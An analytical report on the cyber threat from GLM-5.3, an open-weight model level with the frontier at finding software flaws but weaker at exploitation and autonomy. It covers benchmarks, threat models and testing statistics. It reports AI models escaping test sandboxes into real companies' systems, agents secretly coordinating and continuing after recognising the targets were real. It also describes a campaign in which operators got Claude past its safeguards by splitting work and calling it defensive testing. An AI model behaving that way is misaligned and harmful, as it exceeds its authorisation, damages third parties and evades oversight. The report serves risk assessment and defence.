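# Assessing the threat from an AI model that matches the frontier in one dangerous skill but lags in autonomy

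## A model that is strong in one dangerous skill and weaker elsewhere

GLM-5.3 is a large language model that the Beijing company Z.ai announced on August 14, 2026. Models of this kind can work as agents, issuing commands to a computer and using the results to choose the next command. GLM-5.3 scored level with the best models of its month at finding software flaws, a skill useful to both attackers and defenders. It trailed them at building attacks from those flaws and at some kinds of long independent work.

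These scores come from Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.3. In the CyberGym benchmark, a model receives the source code of real programs and has to trigger known flaws in them. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, according to Z.ai's documentation page *GLM-5.3*, against 83.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, in which a model must turn a known flaw into a working attack, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. GLM-5.3 also trails outside security. Terminal-Bench 3.0 consists of command-line jobs, and Z.ai allowed each attempt up to 600 turns and ten hours. Z.ai's model card, also titled *GLM-5.3*, lists a score of 28.3% for the model, against 33.7% and 34.6% for the two leaders in the same table.

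| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a known flaw | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench: build an attack from a flaw | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym: attack-building tasks completed in six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

Z.ai labels the Anthropic scores inconsistently. Its documentation lists them under Mythos 5, while its model card lists the same numbers under Claude Fable 5 "w/ fallback".

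GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to be meaningful. The lead is about eleven tasks out of 1,507, and Z.ai ran the set once, so chance alone could move the score by nearly a percentage point. The three models can reasonably be treated as level. This is narrow parity, which means equalling the frontier (the most capable AI models existing at a stated date) in one skill, within a stated margin, while trailing it in others. Z.ai's result is parity with the frontier of August 2026, within one percentage point, at triggering known flaws from source code.

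"Weak autonomy" is a loose label for GLM-5.3, which keeps up with leading models on some long tasks and falls behind on others. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of 105 command-line tasks with time limits of four to eight hours, it scored 28.5%, practically the same as GPT-5.6 Sol (28.6%) and above Fable 5 (23.8%). The pattern is more consistent in security. The security research firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, though still short of the leaders.

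GLM-5.3 is also an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its parameters (the numbers set during training) and run or modify it. Z.ai delayed the download for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported at the launch.

### From a flaw to an attack

Every large program contains mistakes. Most are only a nuisance, but a few are vulnerabilities, which let an outsider read, change or run things without the owner's permission by sending the program the right input. A cyberattack that starts from a vulnerability typically has five stages.

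The attacker first has to find a flaw, a step called vulnerability discovery. This step yields only the flaw's location in the code and, if the finder is careful, an input that proves the flaw is real, for instance by crashing the program. If the software's maintainers do not know about the flaw or have not yet fixed it, it is a zero-day, and no update protects the people who run the program. Z.ai reports that its models have identified 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, counted after expert review and the removal of duplicates. The oldest had been in the code for roughly 40 years.

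The next step is an exploit, which is working code that uses a vulnerability to make a system do something its owner does not allow. This takes more than crashing the program, and ExploitBench scores the steps along the way. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses this benchmark and describes it in *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The tasks cover 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each vulnerability, a model can earn up to 16 markers of progress, from reaching the faulty code and reproducing a crash to running code of the attacker's choosing. Because a model can earn the early markers without reaching the last, GLM-5.3's score of 54.4% is a share of markers and does not mean that it completed half of the exploits.

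The other three stages take place on the victim's network. The attacker uses the exploit to get into one machine. That machine seldom holds anything of great value, so the attacker then moves through the network, learning its layout and gaining access to more machines, preferably without setting off an alarm. Finally, the attacker carries out the goal, which may be to steal data, lock it for ransom or shut down a service. Many real attacks skip the first two stages because the attacker can get in with a stolen password or an old flaw that the victim never fixed.

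Researchers often treat the early stages as a field of their own. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey with authors from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers only discovering flaws, validating them (which can include building an exploit as proof) and fixing them, not what an attacker does afterwards. It also notes that discovery and validation serve attackers and defenders alike, while fixing is mainly defensive. A high score at finding flaws therefore measures a skill used both at the start of an attack and in a maintainer's routine work.

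A model can have more or less autonomy at each of these stages. Lbath and colleagues measure autonomy by how much of a task remains for a human, on a scale from A0 to A5 modelled on the levels of driving automation. At A1, the system advises a person who performs every action. At A3, it plans and runs the task, but a person still prepares each target or steps in when it gets stuck. At A4, it finishes the task on a given target with no intervention, and at A5 it also picks its own targets and works through many of them over long periods. Lbath and colleagues rate each task separately, which matters for a model like GLM-5.3. They found that AI agents had discovered, validated and patched real vulnerabilities without human intervention by October 2025, and that within months open-weight models could also discover and validate them unaided. A model can therefore find a flaw without help and still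 be unable to carry an attack through to its goal. Such a model lacks long-horizon autonomy, the ability to plan, act and recover from errors over many steps without human help.

### How one skill gets ahead

Developers build a language model in two phases. In pretraining, the model learns to predict enormous quantities of text, which produces a base model with broad knowledge. In post-training, the developer trains it further on chosen examples and tasks, and if these focus on some skills more than others, the model's abilities tend to be uneven. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released two months earlier, so all the differences between them come from post-training.

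Z.ai deliberately trained the model to discover vulnerabilities, using vulnerability discovery data and practice environments, so its description of the resulting cyber capability as "emergent" is only partly right. The company says it did not expect the ability to keep growing so quickly, or the model to begin planning across several stages of exploitation.

Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a scoring procedure rewards successful attempts, making the rewarded behaviour more likely. The method needs many tasks and a reliable score, and finding flaws provides both. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the technical report on another model, describes training agents to reproduce recorded vulnerabilities, drawing on OSS-Fuzz, a project that tests open-source software by feeding it huge numbers of generated inputs. According to the report, OSS-Fuzz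 supplies tens of thousands of cases that people have confirmed by hand, more than any other kind of security task offers.

The developers still had to work out how to score attempts. A complex program can crash in dozens of ways, so rewarding any crash would teach the agent to find the easiest one. A second language model acting as judge gave inconsistent verdicts on the same attempt. The developers settled on comparing two recorded facts, the type of flaw and where in the code the crash occurs. A program can do this automatically for as many attempts as the training needs.

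Long practice tasks are harder to create. Z.ai writes that as agents improve, much of the difficulty shifts from the model to the practice environment, which must run, allow reliable checking and resemble real professional work. The company now uses AI agents to generate environments with hidden information and many steps that depend on one another. Another agent then attempts each task to confirm that it can be solved. People still do a meaningful part of this work.

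Training in one skill also doesn't reliably improve related skills. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), a report on training models for security work, compared versions of the same models on capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security puzzles solved by retrieving a hidden string. Extra training in coding sometimes clearly improved the results and sometimes made them substantially worse, depending on whether the training data taught security reasoning. The same project trained a smaller model on examples of exploitation to try to move it from triggering flaws to exploiting them. Coverage of the exploitation markers rose from 12.96% to 19.05%, and the model went beyond reproducing the flaw in two cases. This small gain is consistent with the drop in GLM-5.3's scores from CyberGym to ExploitBench.

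A model's weaker skills can improve quickly. GLM-5.3 scored 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0, up from 4.6% for GLM-5.2, and its ExploitBench score more than doubled, both without a new base model. Z.ai summarized its security results by writing, "Capability is growing fastest exactly where we are furthest behind." Two months of further training can therefore invalidate an assessment that relies on a model's poor autonomy.

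### Lags that differ by domain and by date

The gap between a model and the frontier is often expressed as the time since the frontier was at that model's level. CAISI did this for GLM-5.2, which was released on June 16, 2026. It pooled the results of many benchmarks using item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of questions and the ability of test-takers together. GLM-5.2's overall ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, from December 2025, while its cyber ability was close to that of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore about six months behind the frontier overall and about four months behind in cyber.

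The individual scores behind those averages differ far more. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Mythos Preview, a leading closed model of April 2026, scored 99.5%. On ExploitBench, they scored 21.4% and 57.2%. On PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a program in another programming language, they scored 41.7% and 80.1%. CAISI keeps PortBench private, so no developer can have trained on its tasks. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it as significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

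Even within security, the lag depends on the length of the task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on short, separate security tasks and on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where an attacker must complete a chain of dependent steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the model trailed the frontier by about four months on the short tasks and nearly seven on the ranges. AISI treats the figure for the ranges as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests.

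Other measurements reverse CAISI's ordering. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the research group's measurements, put the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the frontier overall in May 2026. In October it put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on an index of cyber ability alone. The dates, models and tests all differ from CAISI's, so the two findings do not strictly conflict, but they rule out any general statement that open-weight models are "ahead on cyber". GLM-5.3 had drawn level on CyberGym in August, so its lag on Epoch's broader index also shows how little of the cyber domain parity on one test may cover.

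Whether a model matches the frontier can depend on the date of the frontier used for comparison. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, clearly behind Mythos 5's 78.0% but close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, the frontier model of four months earlier. The comparison with Mythos Preview is rough because Z.ai and CAISI ran the test differently, though their scores for GLM-5.2 differ by only three points. It may well be the more useful comparison for assessing danger, because the arrival of a better model doesn't make a computer network safer unless defenders have used that model to fix the vulnerabilities the weaker one can find.

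### Whether weak autonomy makes the skill safe

The argument for reassurance is that an attack is a series of dependent steps, and failure at any one of them can end it. Small differences in reliability at each step therefore become large differences in success over a long attack. One of AISI's ranges, for example, has 32 steps. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time, and cannot recover from a mistake, would finish in about 19% of its attempts. At 99% per step, it would finish in about 72%.

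Modest reliability ruins a long attack but does little harm to a search for flaws, because the attempts are independent, a failed attempt wastes only computing time, and an automatic check picks out the successes. A model with a 2% chance of finding a flaw on each attempt would find it at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time.

People can take over the stages of an attack that the model does badly, so its weak autonomy offers less protection than it would if the model had to work alone. Even in that case the protection would be partial, because an attacker with many possible victims can fail against most of them and still succeed. Criminal groups and intelligence services were breaking into networks long before language models existed, and they already have people for the later stages, but they may lack a supply of new vulnerabilities. Lbath and colleagues observe that the usual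 practice of giving maintainers a fixed period, commonly 90 days, to fix a flaw before its details become public rests on the assumption that discovery is scarce. They cite an estimate that other people rediscover only about 5.7% of privately held zero-days in a year. A model that anyone can download and that finds flaws cheaply puts that assumption in doubt, even if it performs badly on its own inside a network.

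Weak autonomy would make the strong skill safe only if nobody could supply the missing stages of an attack, which is hard to believe of software security. It would make the skill less dangerous if supplying those stages remained slow and expensive enough to limit the number of attacks. It would change the kind of danger if the model mainly helped attackers who are already competent, whereas a fully autonomous model would also equip people with no skill. Much depends on how far through an attack the model can get before it needs help. Anthropic, which sells competing models, tested GLM-5.3 in September, and *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that the model can build complete exploits autonomously. On that evidence, an attacker using it would need skill mostly for the stages after the exploit.

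## Describing how harm could occur: helping a person or running the attack

An attacker who used GLM-5.3 to build an exploit would still have to get through the victim's network afterwards. Experienced attackers can do this but others can't, so the model's danger depends heavily on who is using it. Security specialists account for this with a threat model, which describes who might cause a particular harm, by what steps and with what help.

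### What goes into a threat model

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, build a threat model from an actor, a type of attack and a target. Their actors fall into tiers, from novices with no technical knowledge to well-resourced states. In their example, an AI system helps a technical non-expert find and exploit vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. They count the system as helping if it makes the non-expert as effective as someone at least one tier higher, which means at least what they call a cybersecurity apprentice.

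The threat model should also record what the actor already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a ladder leading up to a gate, the point at which a given harm becomes feasible for a given actor. The rungs are the skills, money, staff and access needed to reach it. Most actors start partway up. An AI model adds some rungs, but others may still be missing. The gate's height represents how difficult the harm is to cause, not how severe it would be. On this picture, a single skill may be decisive for an actor who lacks only that rung, but it is worth little to one who lacks five.

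In *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, recommends listing the steps of the attack in order and then looking for bottlenecks, the steps that stop most attackers. Developers can then choose tests of the model's ability at those steps. The Forum also recommends writing down the assumptions, including the tools and skills the attack requires, so that others can challenge them.

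One possible threat model for GLM-5.3 involves a ransomware group of six people who know how to move through a company's network but have never found a zero-day. They target mid-sized companies that all use the same commercial software. The group already has servers, a way to collect payment, and people for the last three stages of the attack. GLM-5.3 finds vulnerabilities and does much of the work of building an exploit, but the group still has to make the exploit reliable and avoid detection. If it succeeds, it can break into companies whose software is fully up to date, whereas before it relied on stolen passwords and flaws that victims had neglected to fix.

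If the actor is instead a student with no experience, the model adds the same skill, but either the student has to learn the last three stages or the model has to do them.

### When a person supplies the planning

Human uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with the other tools available. The model doesn't need long-horizon autonomy, because the person chooses the victim, divides up the work, notices when something has gone wrong and picks it up again the next day. The model only has to do one piece better or more cheaply than the alternatives, and produce something the person can check and use. Vulnerability discovery suits this arrangement well, because the person can confirm a bug by running the program on the input that crashes it.

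A novice needs much more from a model than an expert does. Novices don't know which questions to ask, may not recognize a wrong answer and lack the skill to do the work themselves, so the model has to cover every stage of the attack, at least as a teacher. A model with narrow parity is poorly suited to that. It should be most useful to attackers who mainly lack the ability to find vulnerabilities, including many criminal groups and probably the intelligence services of smaller states. The best-funded state teams already employ people who find zero-days, so they would gain volume and speed more than any new ability.

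According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers' safety policies concentrate on low-skilled attackers and generally set no thresholds for highly skilled, well-resourced ones. The Forum's reasons include that skilled groups may get less immediate value from the tools, but it concedes that these groups may be capable of the greatest harm. Amazon's threshold is closer to the case of GLM-5.3. It covers a model that enables a moderately skilled person, with roughly an undergraduate's understanding of offensive security, to discover valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation.

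When a model helps people carry out an attack rather than running it alone, the people's time limits the scale. Someone has to check the model's output, run each intrusion and deal with each victim, and a group of six can do only so much of that in a week. A good exploit raises the limit somewhat, since the group can use it to enter many organizations at once, but each intrusion still adds to the work they have to do after entry.

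To show that the model doesn't help people carry out attacks, evaluators would have to compare people working with it against similar people working without it, at every relevant skill level, and find no useful difference. Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the threat models that demand the least sophisticated abilities, because they think a system that can't enable even those is unlikely to be of high concern elsewhere. That reasoning is sensible for a model whose skills rise together, but less safe for one like GLM-5.3, which could fail to get a novice through an attack and still give an expert the one thing they lacked. Finding no benefit for novices is therefore weak evidence that experienced criminals wouldn't benefit. For them, more relevant evidence would be that existing tools find the same flaws as cheaply as GLM-5.3 does, or that few of the flaws it finds are serious enough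 to exploit.

### When the model supplies the planning

In autonomous misuse, a person gives the model a harmful goal and the model carries out most or all of the attack. It therefore needs long-horizon autonomy and has to keep track of what it learns about the network over hours or days. It also has to judge its own results correctly, because nobody else is checking them. Every stage has to meet a minimum standard, so the model's weakest relevant skill matters more than its strongest.

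A model may not need to match the frontier at discovering vulnerabilities to be dangerous on this route. Many real attacks start from a stolen password, so a model with mediocre discovery and excellent persistence could be more dangerous here than GLM-5.3.

People with no skill or staff of their own gain the most ability. Organized groups mainly gain the ability to launch more attacks, because scale is now limited by computing costs, the model's failure rate and the chance that defenders notice. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a fully autonomous system could work continuously and against many targets at once, whereas operators' expertise and availability limit attacks that need people.

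Repeated failure on realistic networks would be good evidence that this route is closed, provided the evaluators had tried hard to make the model succeed. This effort, called elicitation, includes better prompts, more tools, a larger budget and further training. Goemans and colleagues note that evaluators may not try hard enough, or may lack the private data on vulnerabilities that a state could use for training. The model might also deliberately underperform, though they thought this very unlikely for the models of 2024. They add that a developer cannot effectively withdraw an open model once people have copied it, so the argument for its safety has to anticipate future improvements in how people use it.

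The table covers both routes for a model with GLM-5.3's mix of strengths and weaknesses. Its entries are judgements rather than measurements.

| Actor | Already has | Human uplift | Autonomous misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | A computer and a little money | Small: may obtain a flaw or an exploit, but cannot plan the later stages or spot the model's errors | Occasional success against poorly protected victims; cannot rescue an attempt that stalls |
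| Criminal group | Operators, servers, stolen passwords and a way to get paid, but few zero-days | Large: fills the main gap | Moderate: the model does routine work on many victims and staff take over when it gets stuck |
| State team | Specialists for every stage, its own exploits and time | Moderate: more flaws, sooner, in a wider range of products | Small for important targets, where a clumsy model could expose the operation; larger for minor ones |

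Better autonomy would change the novice's prospects most, whereas the criminal group's main benefit is available already.

### Why finding a flaw is different from using one

Whoever finds a vulnerability or develops an exploit can write it down, sell it or give it away. Someone else can use it in an attack months later without knowing how it was found or developed. One success by a model can therefore help many attackers, none of whom needs access to the model.

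Google described a case of this kind of cooperation in May 2026. Axios' *AI-assisted hacking is already here, Google warns* (2026) reports that several established crime groups worked together on a previously unknown flaw, then used AI-assisted code to exploit it. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for administering computer systems. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) reports that the groups planned to use the exploit against many victims, but errors in how they implemented it probably interfered. Google told the vendor, which now offers a patch.

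The exploit was also only one part of an attack. It would have bypassed the second step of a two-step login, but the attackers would still have needed valid usernames and passwords, according to The Signal's *Google* (2026). Getting those is a real obstacle for a novice, but a much smaller one for criminals, who already steal and trade passwords in bulk.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of the company's Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, says cyber operations have historically been limited by the supply of working exploits and the supply of skilled people to use them. It describes several groups that used Claude around the clock to develop exploits, in operations Anthropic calls "exploit foundries". One was a Chinese-speaking espionage group, two of whose operators were undergraduates. Its workflow for examining network equipment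 produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month. The group kept the exploits that worked in a private collection and used a separate workflow to try to break into the same kinds of equipment at government organizations.

Anthropic nevertheless thinks commentators worry too much about exploits, and that the greater risk is AI speeding up every stage of an attack and reducing the resources each one takes. Its cases give this some support. Suspected affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters mostly got in with stolen credentials, and in one breach they went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. But the attackers in these cases were using Anthropic's weaker models, and Anthropic could ban them. Their choices may not show what criminals would do with a model that matches the frontier at finding flaws and runs on their own computers.

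An exploit also becomes less useful over time. It usually works only on certain versions of a program, and once the maintainers publish a fix, it stops working against anyone who installs that fix. Defenders also benefit from how easily software is copied, since one patch can protect many machines.

Laboratory skill is much harder to pass on. A model can write out a biological procedure, but somebody has to carry it out by hand, often over several days, and notice when the cells look wrong. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks resembling the steps in making a virus. Half could use the internet and the leading language models of mid-2025, and the other half could use only the internet. Four of the 77 people with language models completed the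 core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Participants with language models tended to get further through the procedures, and a pooled analysis estimated that they were about 1.4 times as successful on a typical task as participants without them, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that watching someone do a procedure teaches things that text does not.

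The help was much clearer on tasks done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that language models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions and coding tasks from about 5% to over 17%. The two results differ because a novice can have an answer without being able to act on it. That gap is narrower in software, where a working exploit does part of the job when someone runs it. The stages that follow an exploit still take skill, and a model's explanations may leave a novice about as stuck there as the people in the laboratory were.

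### An espionage campaign run largely by Claude

Real operations can mix the two routes. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says that the group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

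Human operators chose the targets and built a scaffold, which is software that divides up the work for a model, gives it tools and checks its results. The scaffold gave copies of Claude small technical jobs that each looked legitimate on its own, and the operators told Claude that the work was defensive testing. Claude then mapped the victims' networks, found vulnerabilities, wrote exploits, gathered passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to an intelligence service. The operators had to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final removal of data.

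Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. In the first of its two sample sequences, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving. In the second, Claude spent two to six hours extracting data, and the operator spent five to twenty minutes. If the shorter human times go with the shorter model times, the operator accounted for about 3–5% of the working time.

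These figures leave out much of the human work. Anthropic based its estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of activity during the operation, which would not capture the effort of building the scaffold beforehand. In CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the scaffold was the hardest part and took intensive human labour. He thought the campaign would have needed a team of about ten people without the automation. People also had to check Claude's findings, because it often overstated them and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that did not work.

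Outside experts complained that they could not check the account. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that Anthropic had published no technical traces that defenders could search for, and that existing tools already detect the off-the-shelf methods it described. Anthropic replied that it had shared the traces privately with partners. Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited the company for disclosing the campaign but noted that outsiders could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated. The Stack reported that the AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of "scaring everyone with dubious studies" so that regulators would stamp out open-source models.

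LeCun's charge concerns motive, and Anthropic does have a commercial interest in how people view open models. Easterly's objection weakens the case more as evidence of uplift, because we can't tell how much Claude added without knowing how the same team would have done with ordinary automation. The account is better evidence of how the work was divided, which Klein and the critics describe similarly. A few skilled people supplied the plan and the judgement, and the model did most of the sustained work.

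Anthropic detected the campaign three months before the release of GPT-5.2, which GLM-5.2 roughly matched in CAISI's overall comparison. That comparison does not cover intrusions directly, but it suggests that a model like GLM-5.3 can trail the August 2026 frontier in autonomy and still have about as much as this kind of operation requires.

Anthropic's 2026 report says that the method has since spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. It describes state services, criminals and a single hacktivist running multi-victim campaigns that would have required many skilled operators a year earlier. People typically set the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. The scaffold had demanded the most human work in 2025, but publicly available software now reproduces much of it.

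In a case Google investigated, a suspected criminal broke into an organization's cloud systems and then assembled a set of AI agents from a coding chatbot and written instructions. The agents collected thousands of credentials in under six hours and did their own troubleshooting, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). With GLM-5.3, the opposite division of work would be more natural, with the model supplying the way in and the attacker doing the later work.

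### Harm that nobody asked for

A model can also cause harm without a malicious user, by taking actions that nobody authorized. In 2026, several companies found that their models had entered real organizations' systems during security tests. The models ran with reduced safeguards because the tests were meant to measure their capabilities.

In the most elaborate case, in July, OpenAI's models used previously unknown vulnerabilities to get out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to the models continuing to work on tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents were supposed to work separately, but they found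 a way to leave messages, divided up the work and shared what they discovered. The intrusion into Hugging Face went on for days.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports three incidents, in 141,006 test runs, in which Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. They used basic means, such as weak passwords, and did not exploit any complex vulnerability. In the most serious intrusion described at that point, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data and continued after recognizing that the company was real.

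Anthropic first treated the incidents mainly as operational failures. In September, after a longer investigation that turned up a fourth incident, it concluded that the models had also behaved badly. They tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and were willing to do harm to finish the task. Anthropic found no sign that they had concealed their actions or pursued goals of their own. Each run involved a single copy of Claude, working for roughly 10 to 34 hours.

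Other developers had similar incidents. A configuration error also led to a Meta model hacking another company, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026) relays a report, which Google confirmed, that its Gemini model got into three companies' systems during a May test, in one case by guessing passwords. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by AISI in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

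Weak autonomy makes something like the Hugging Face intrusion less likely, because that took days of work across several systems. It offers less protection against the simpler break-ins. Those also took many hours, so persistence mattered, but some of the models responsible were well behind the frontier of August 2026. The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, and GLM-5.2 already roughly matched the released version of that model in cyber ability.

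A model that could do such a thing would not necessarily do it, and more capable models do not always behave worse. When Anthropic simulated the conditions of one incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Capability scores do not measure how likely GLM-5.3 is to act this way. They are still a reason to test it carefully, because a model that is good at finding flaws may find one in the barrier around it, even if it would accomplish little once outside.

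## Checking whether the model really matches the frontier at finding vulnerabilities

The main evidence that GLM-5.3 matches the frontier at finding flaws is its 84.5% score on CyberGym, which Z.ai measured itself. Anyone relying on that score needs to know what the model did to get it, and whether the same ability would let it find unreported flaws.

### What a CyberGym score measures

Each of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks starts from a flaw that somebody has already found and fixed. The flaws come from 188 open-source projects and from the records of OSS-Fuzz, the automated testing project that also supplies developers with training tasks. In Level 1, the setting that developers usually report, a task goes as follows:

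1. The model receives the program's source code from before the fix, along with a short written description of the flaw.
2. It reads the code, works out how outside input could reach the faulty part, and writes an input meant to make the program crash there.
3. It can try the input on the program, look at the result and revise it, within the limits the evaluator sets.
4. A scoring program runs the input on the versions from before and after the fix. The model succeeds if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't.

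Testing each input on both the vulnerable and patched versions of the program is a good safeguard, because an input that crashes both has hit an unrelated problem and gets no credit. The scoring also needs no human or AI judge.

However, CyberGym gives the model a written description of the flaw, which makes the task much easier than a real search. Axios called the benchmark a test of how well models can find known vulnerabilities, but the Italian technology company noze argues in its analysis, *GLM-5.3*, that it measures something other than finding a vulnerability. That is mostly right, although the model still has to locate the faulty code and understand it well enough to trigger the flaw.

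Someone looking for a new flaw has no description of it and no assurance that one exists. Most of the code they read is sound. They have to decide where to look and when to give up. If the program crashes, they also have to establish whether the cause is new and whether an attacker could use it. The noze analysis cites the CyberGym paper, in which people sorted through 759 raw crashes by hand and confirmed nine zero-days. Many crashes can share one cause, so the other 750 weren't necessarily false alarms, but somebody had to examine about 84 crashes for each new flaw.

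Z.ai says its models have identified 2,436 vulnerabilities, which would be better evidence of real discovery. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders using Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 in critical software. These totals don't show which model is better, because they depend on how many people took part, how much computing they paid for, which programs they chose and how strictly they counted. Comparing discovery skill would require having both models search the same code on the same budget.

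### Parity or a ceiling

GLM-5.3, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may have scored almost the same because they are equally able. They may also have reached the highest score possible in practice, because some tasks have a faulty set-up or a misleading description. If 15% of the tasks were like that, even a far better model would get the same score.

A result from the Chinese security company NSFOCUS rules out a hard limit at that level. NSFOCUS ran GLM-5.3 in its own system, which adds workflows based on the methods of its human attack testers, and solved 1,432 of the 1,507 tasks (95.0%), so at most 5% of the tasks can be impossible. The company sells security products and ran the test itself, but the scoring is automatic, which leaves little room for generous marking.

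The same system had earlier scored 93.6% with GLM-5.2. The two models score 7.3 points apart on their own but only 1.4 points apart inside the NSFOCUS system, a gap of about 21 tasks that could be due to chance. Scores can therefore exceed 84%, but CyberGym has little room above that to distinguish strong models, and much of the remaining improvement depends on the software around the model.

Epoch AI found that both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview scored close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare them, which hid how much better Mythos Preview was at developing exploits. The gap became obvious on newer, harder tests such as ExploitBench, where Mythos Preview averaged 9.55 of the 16 points working alone and GPT-5.5 averaged 4.30, according to The Decoder. GLM-5.3 similarly matches the leaders on CyberGym but completed only about half as many ExploitGym tasks. ExploitBench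 and ExploitGym measure exploit-building, so their results can't settle whether the models also differ at finding flaws, but they make it risky to assume that a tie on CyberGym means a tie in general.

The comparison may also understate what Anthropic's best model, Fable 5, can do. The label "w/ fallback" on Z.ai's model card may mean that a weaker model took over whenever Fable 5's safeguards blocked a request. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) avoided this problem in their joint evaluation of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 by disabling the safeguards of the US models they compared it with.

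### How much difference chance can make

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and a different sample would give a somewhat different score. If a model solves a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the standard error, which is the typical size of this chance variation, is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). This is 0.93 points for a score of 84.5% on 1,507 tasks, and 0.95 points for Mythos 5's score of 83.8%. The standard error of the difference between the two scores is the square root of the sum of the squared standard errors, about 1.3 points.

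GLM-5.3's lead of 0.7 points is therefore about half a standard error. The 95% interval, a range that would contain the true difference in 95% of repeated samples, runs from about −1.9 to +3.3 points, so GLM-5.3 could be slightly worse or slightly better. EvoLink (2026) notes that Z.ai's Chinese documentation gives the score as 83.5% rather than 84.5%, which would move the model from first place to just behind both rivals but wouldn't change the statistical conclusion.

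Both models attempted the same tasks, so a more sensitive test considers only the tasks that one solved and the other didn't. GLM-5.3 solved about 11 more tasks. Under the usual formula, that lead is statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times the square root of the number of tasks on which the models disagreed. They would have to disagree on fewer than about 32 tasks, which is hard to believe when each failed around 240.

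A finding of "no significant difference" is weak evidence that the models are equal, because a small enough test will fail to find a difference between almost any two models. An equivalence test is sounder. The evaluator decides in advance how large a difference would matter, then checks whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. By convention this test uses a 90% interval, which here runs from about −1.5 to +2.9 points. The data therefore support parity within three points but not within one, even though the measured scores are less than one point apart.

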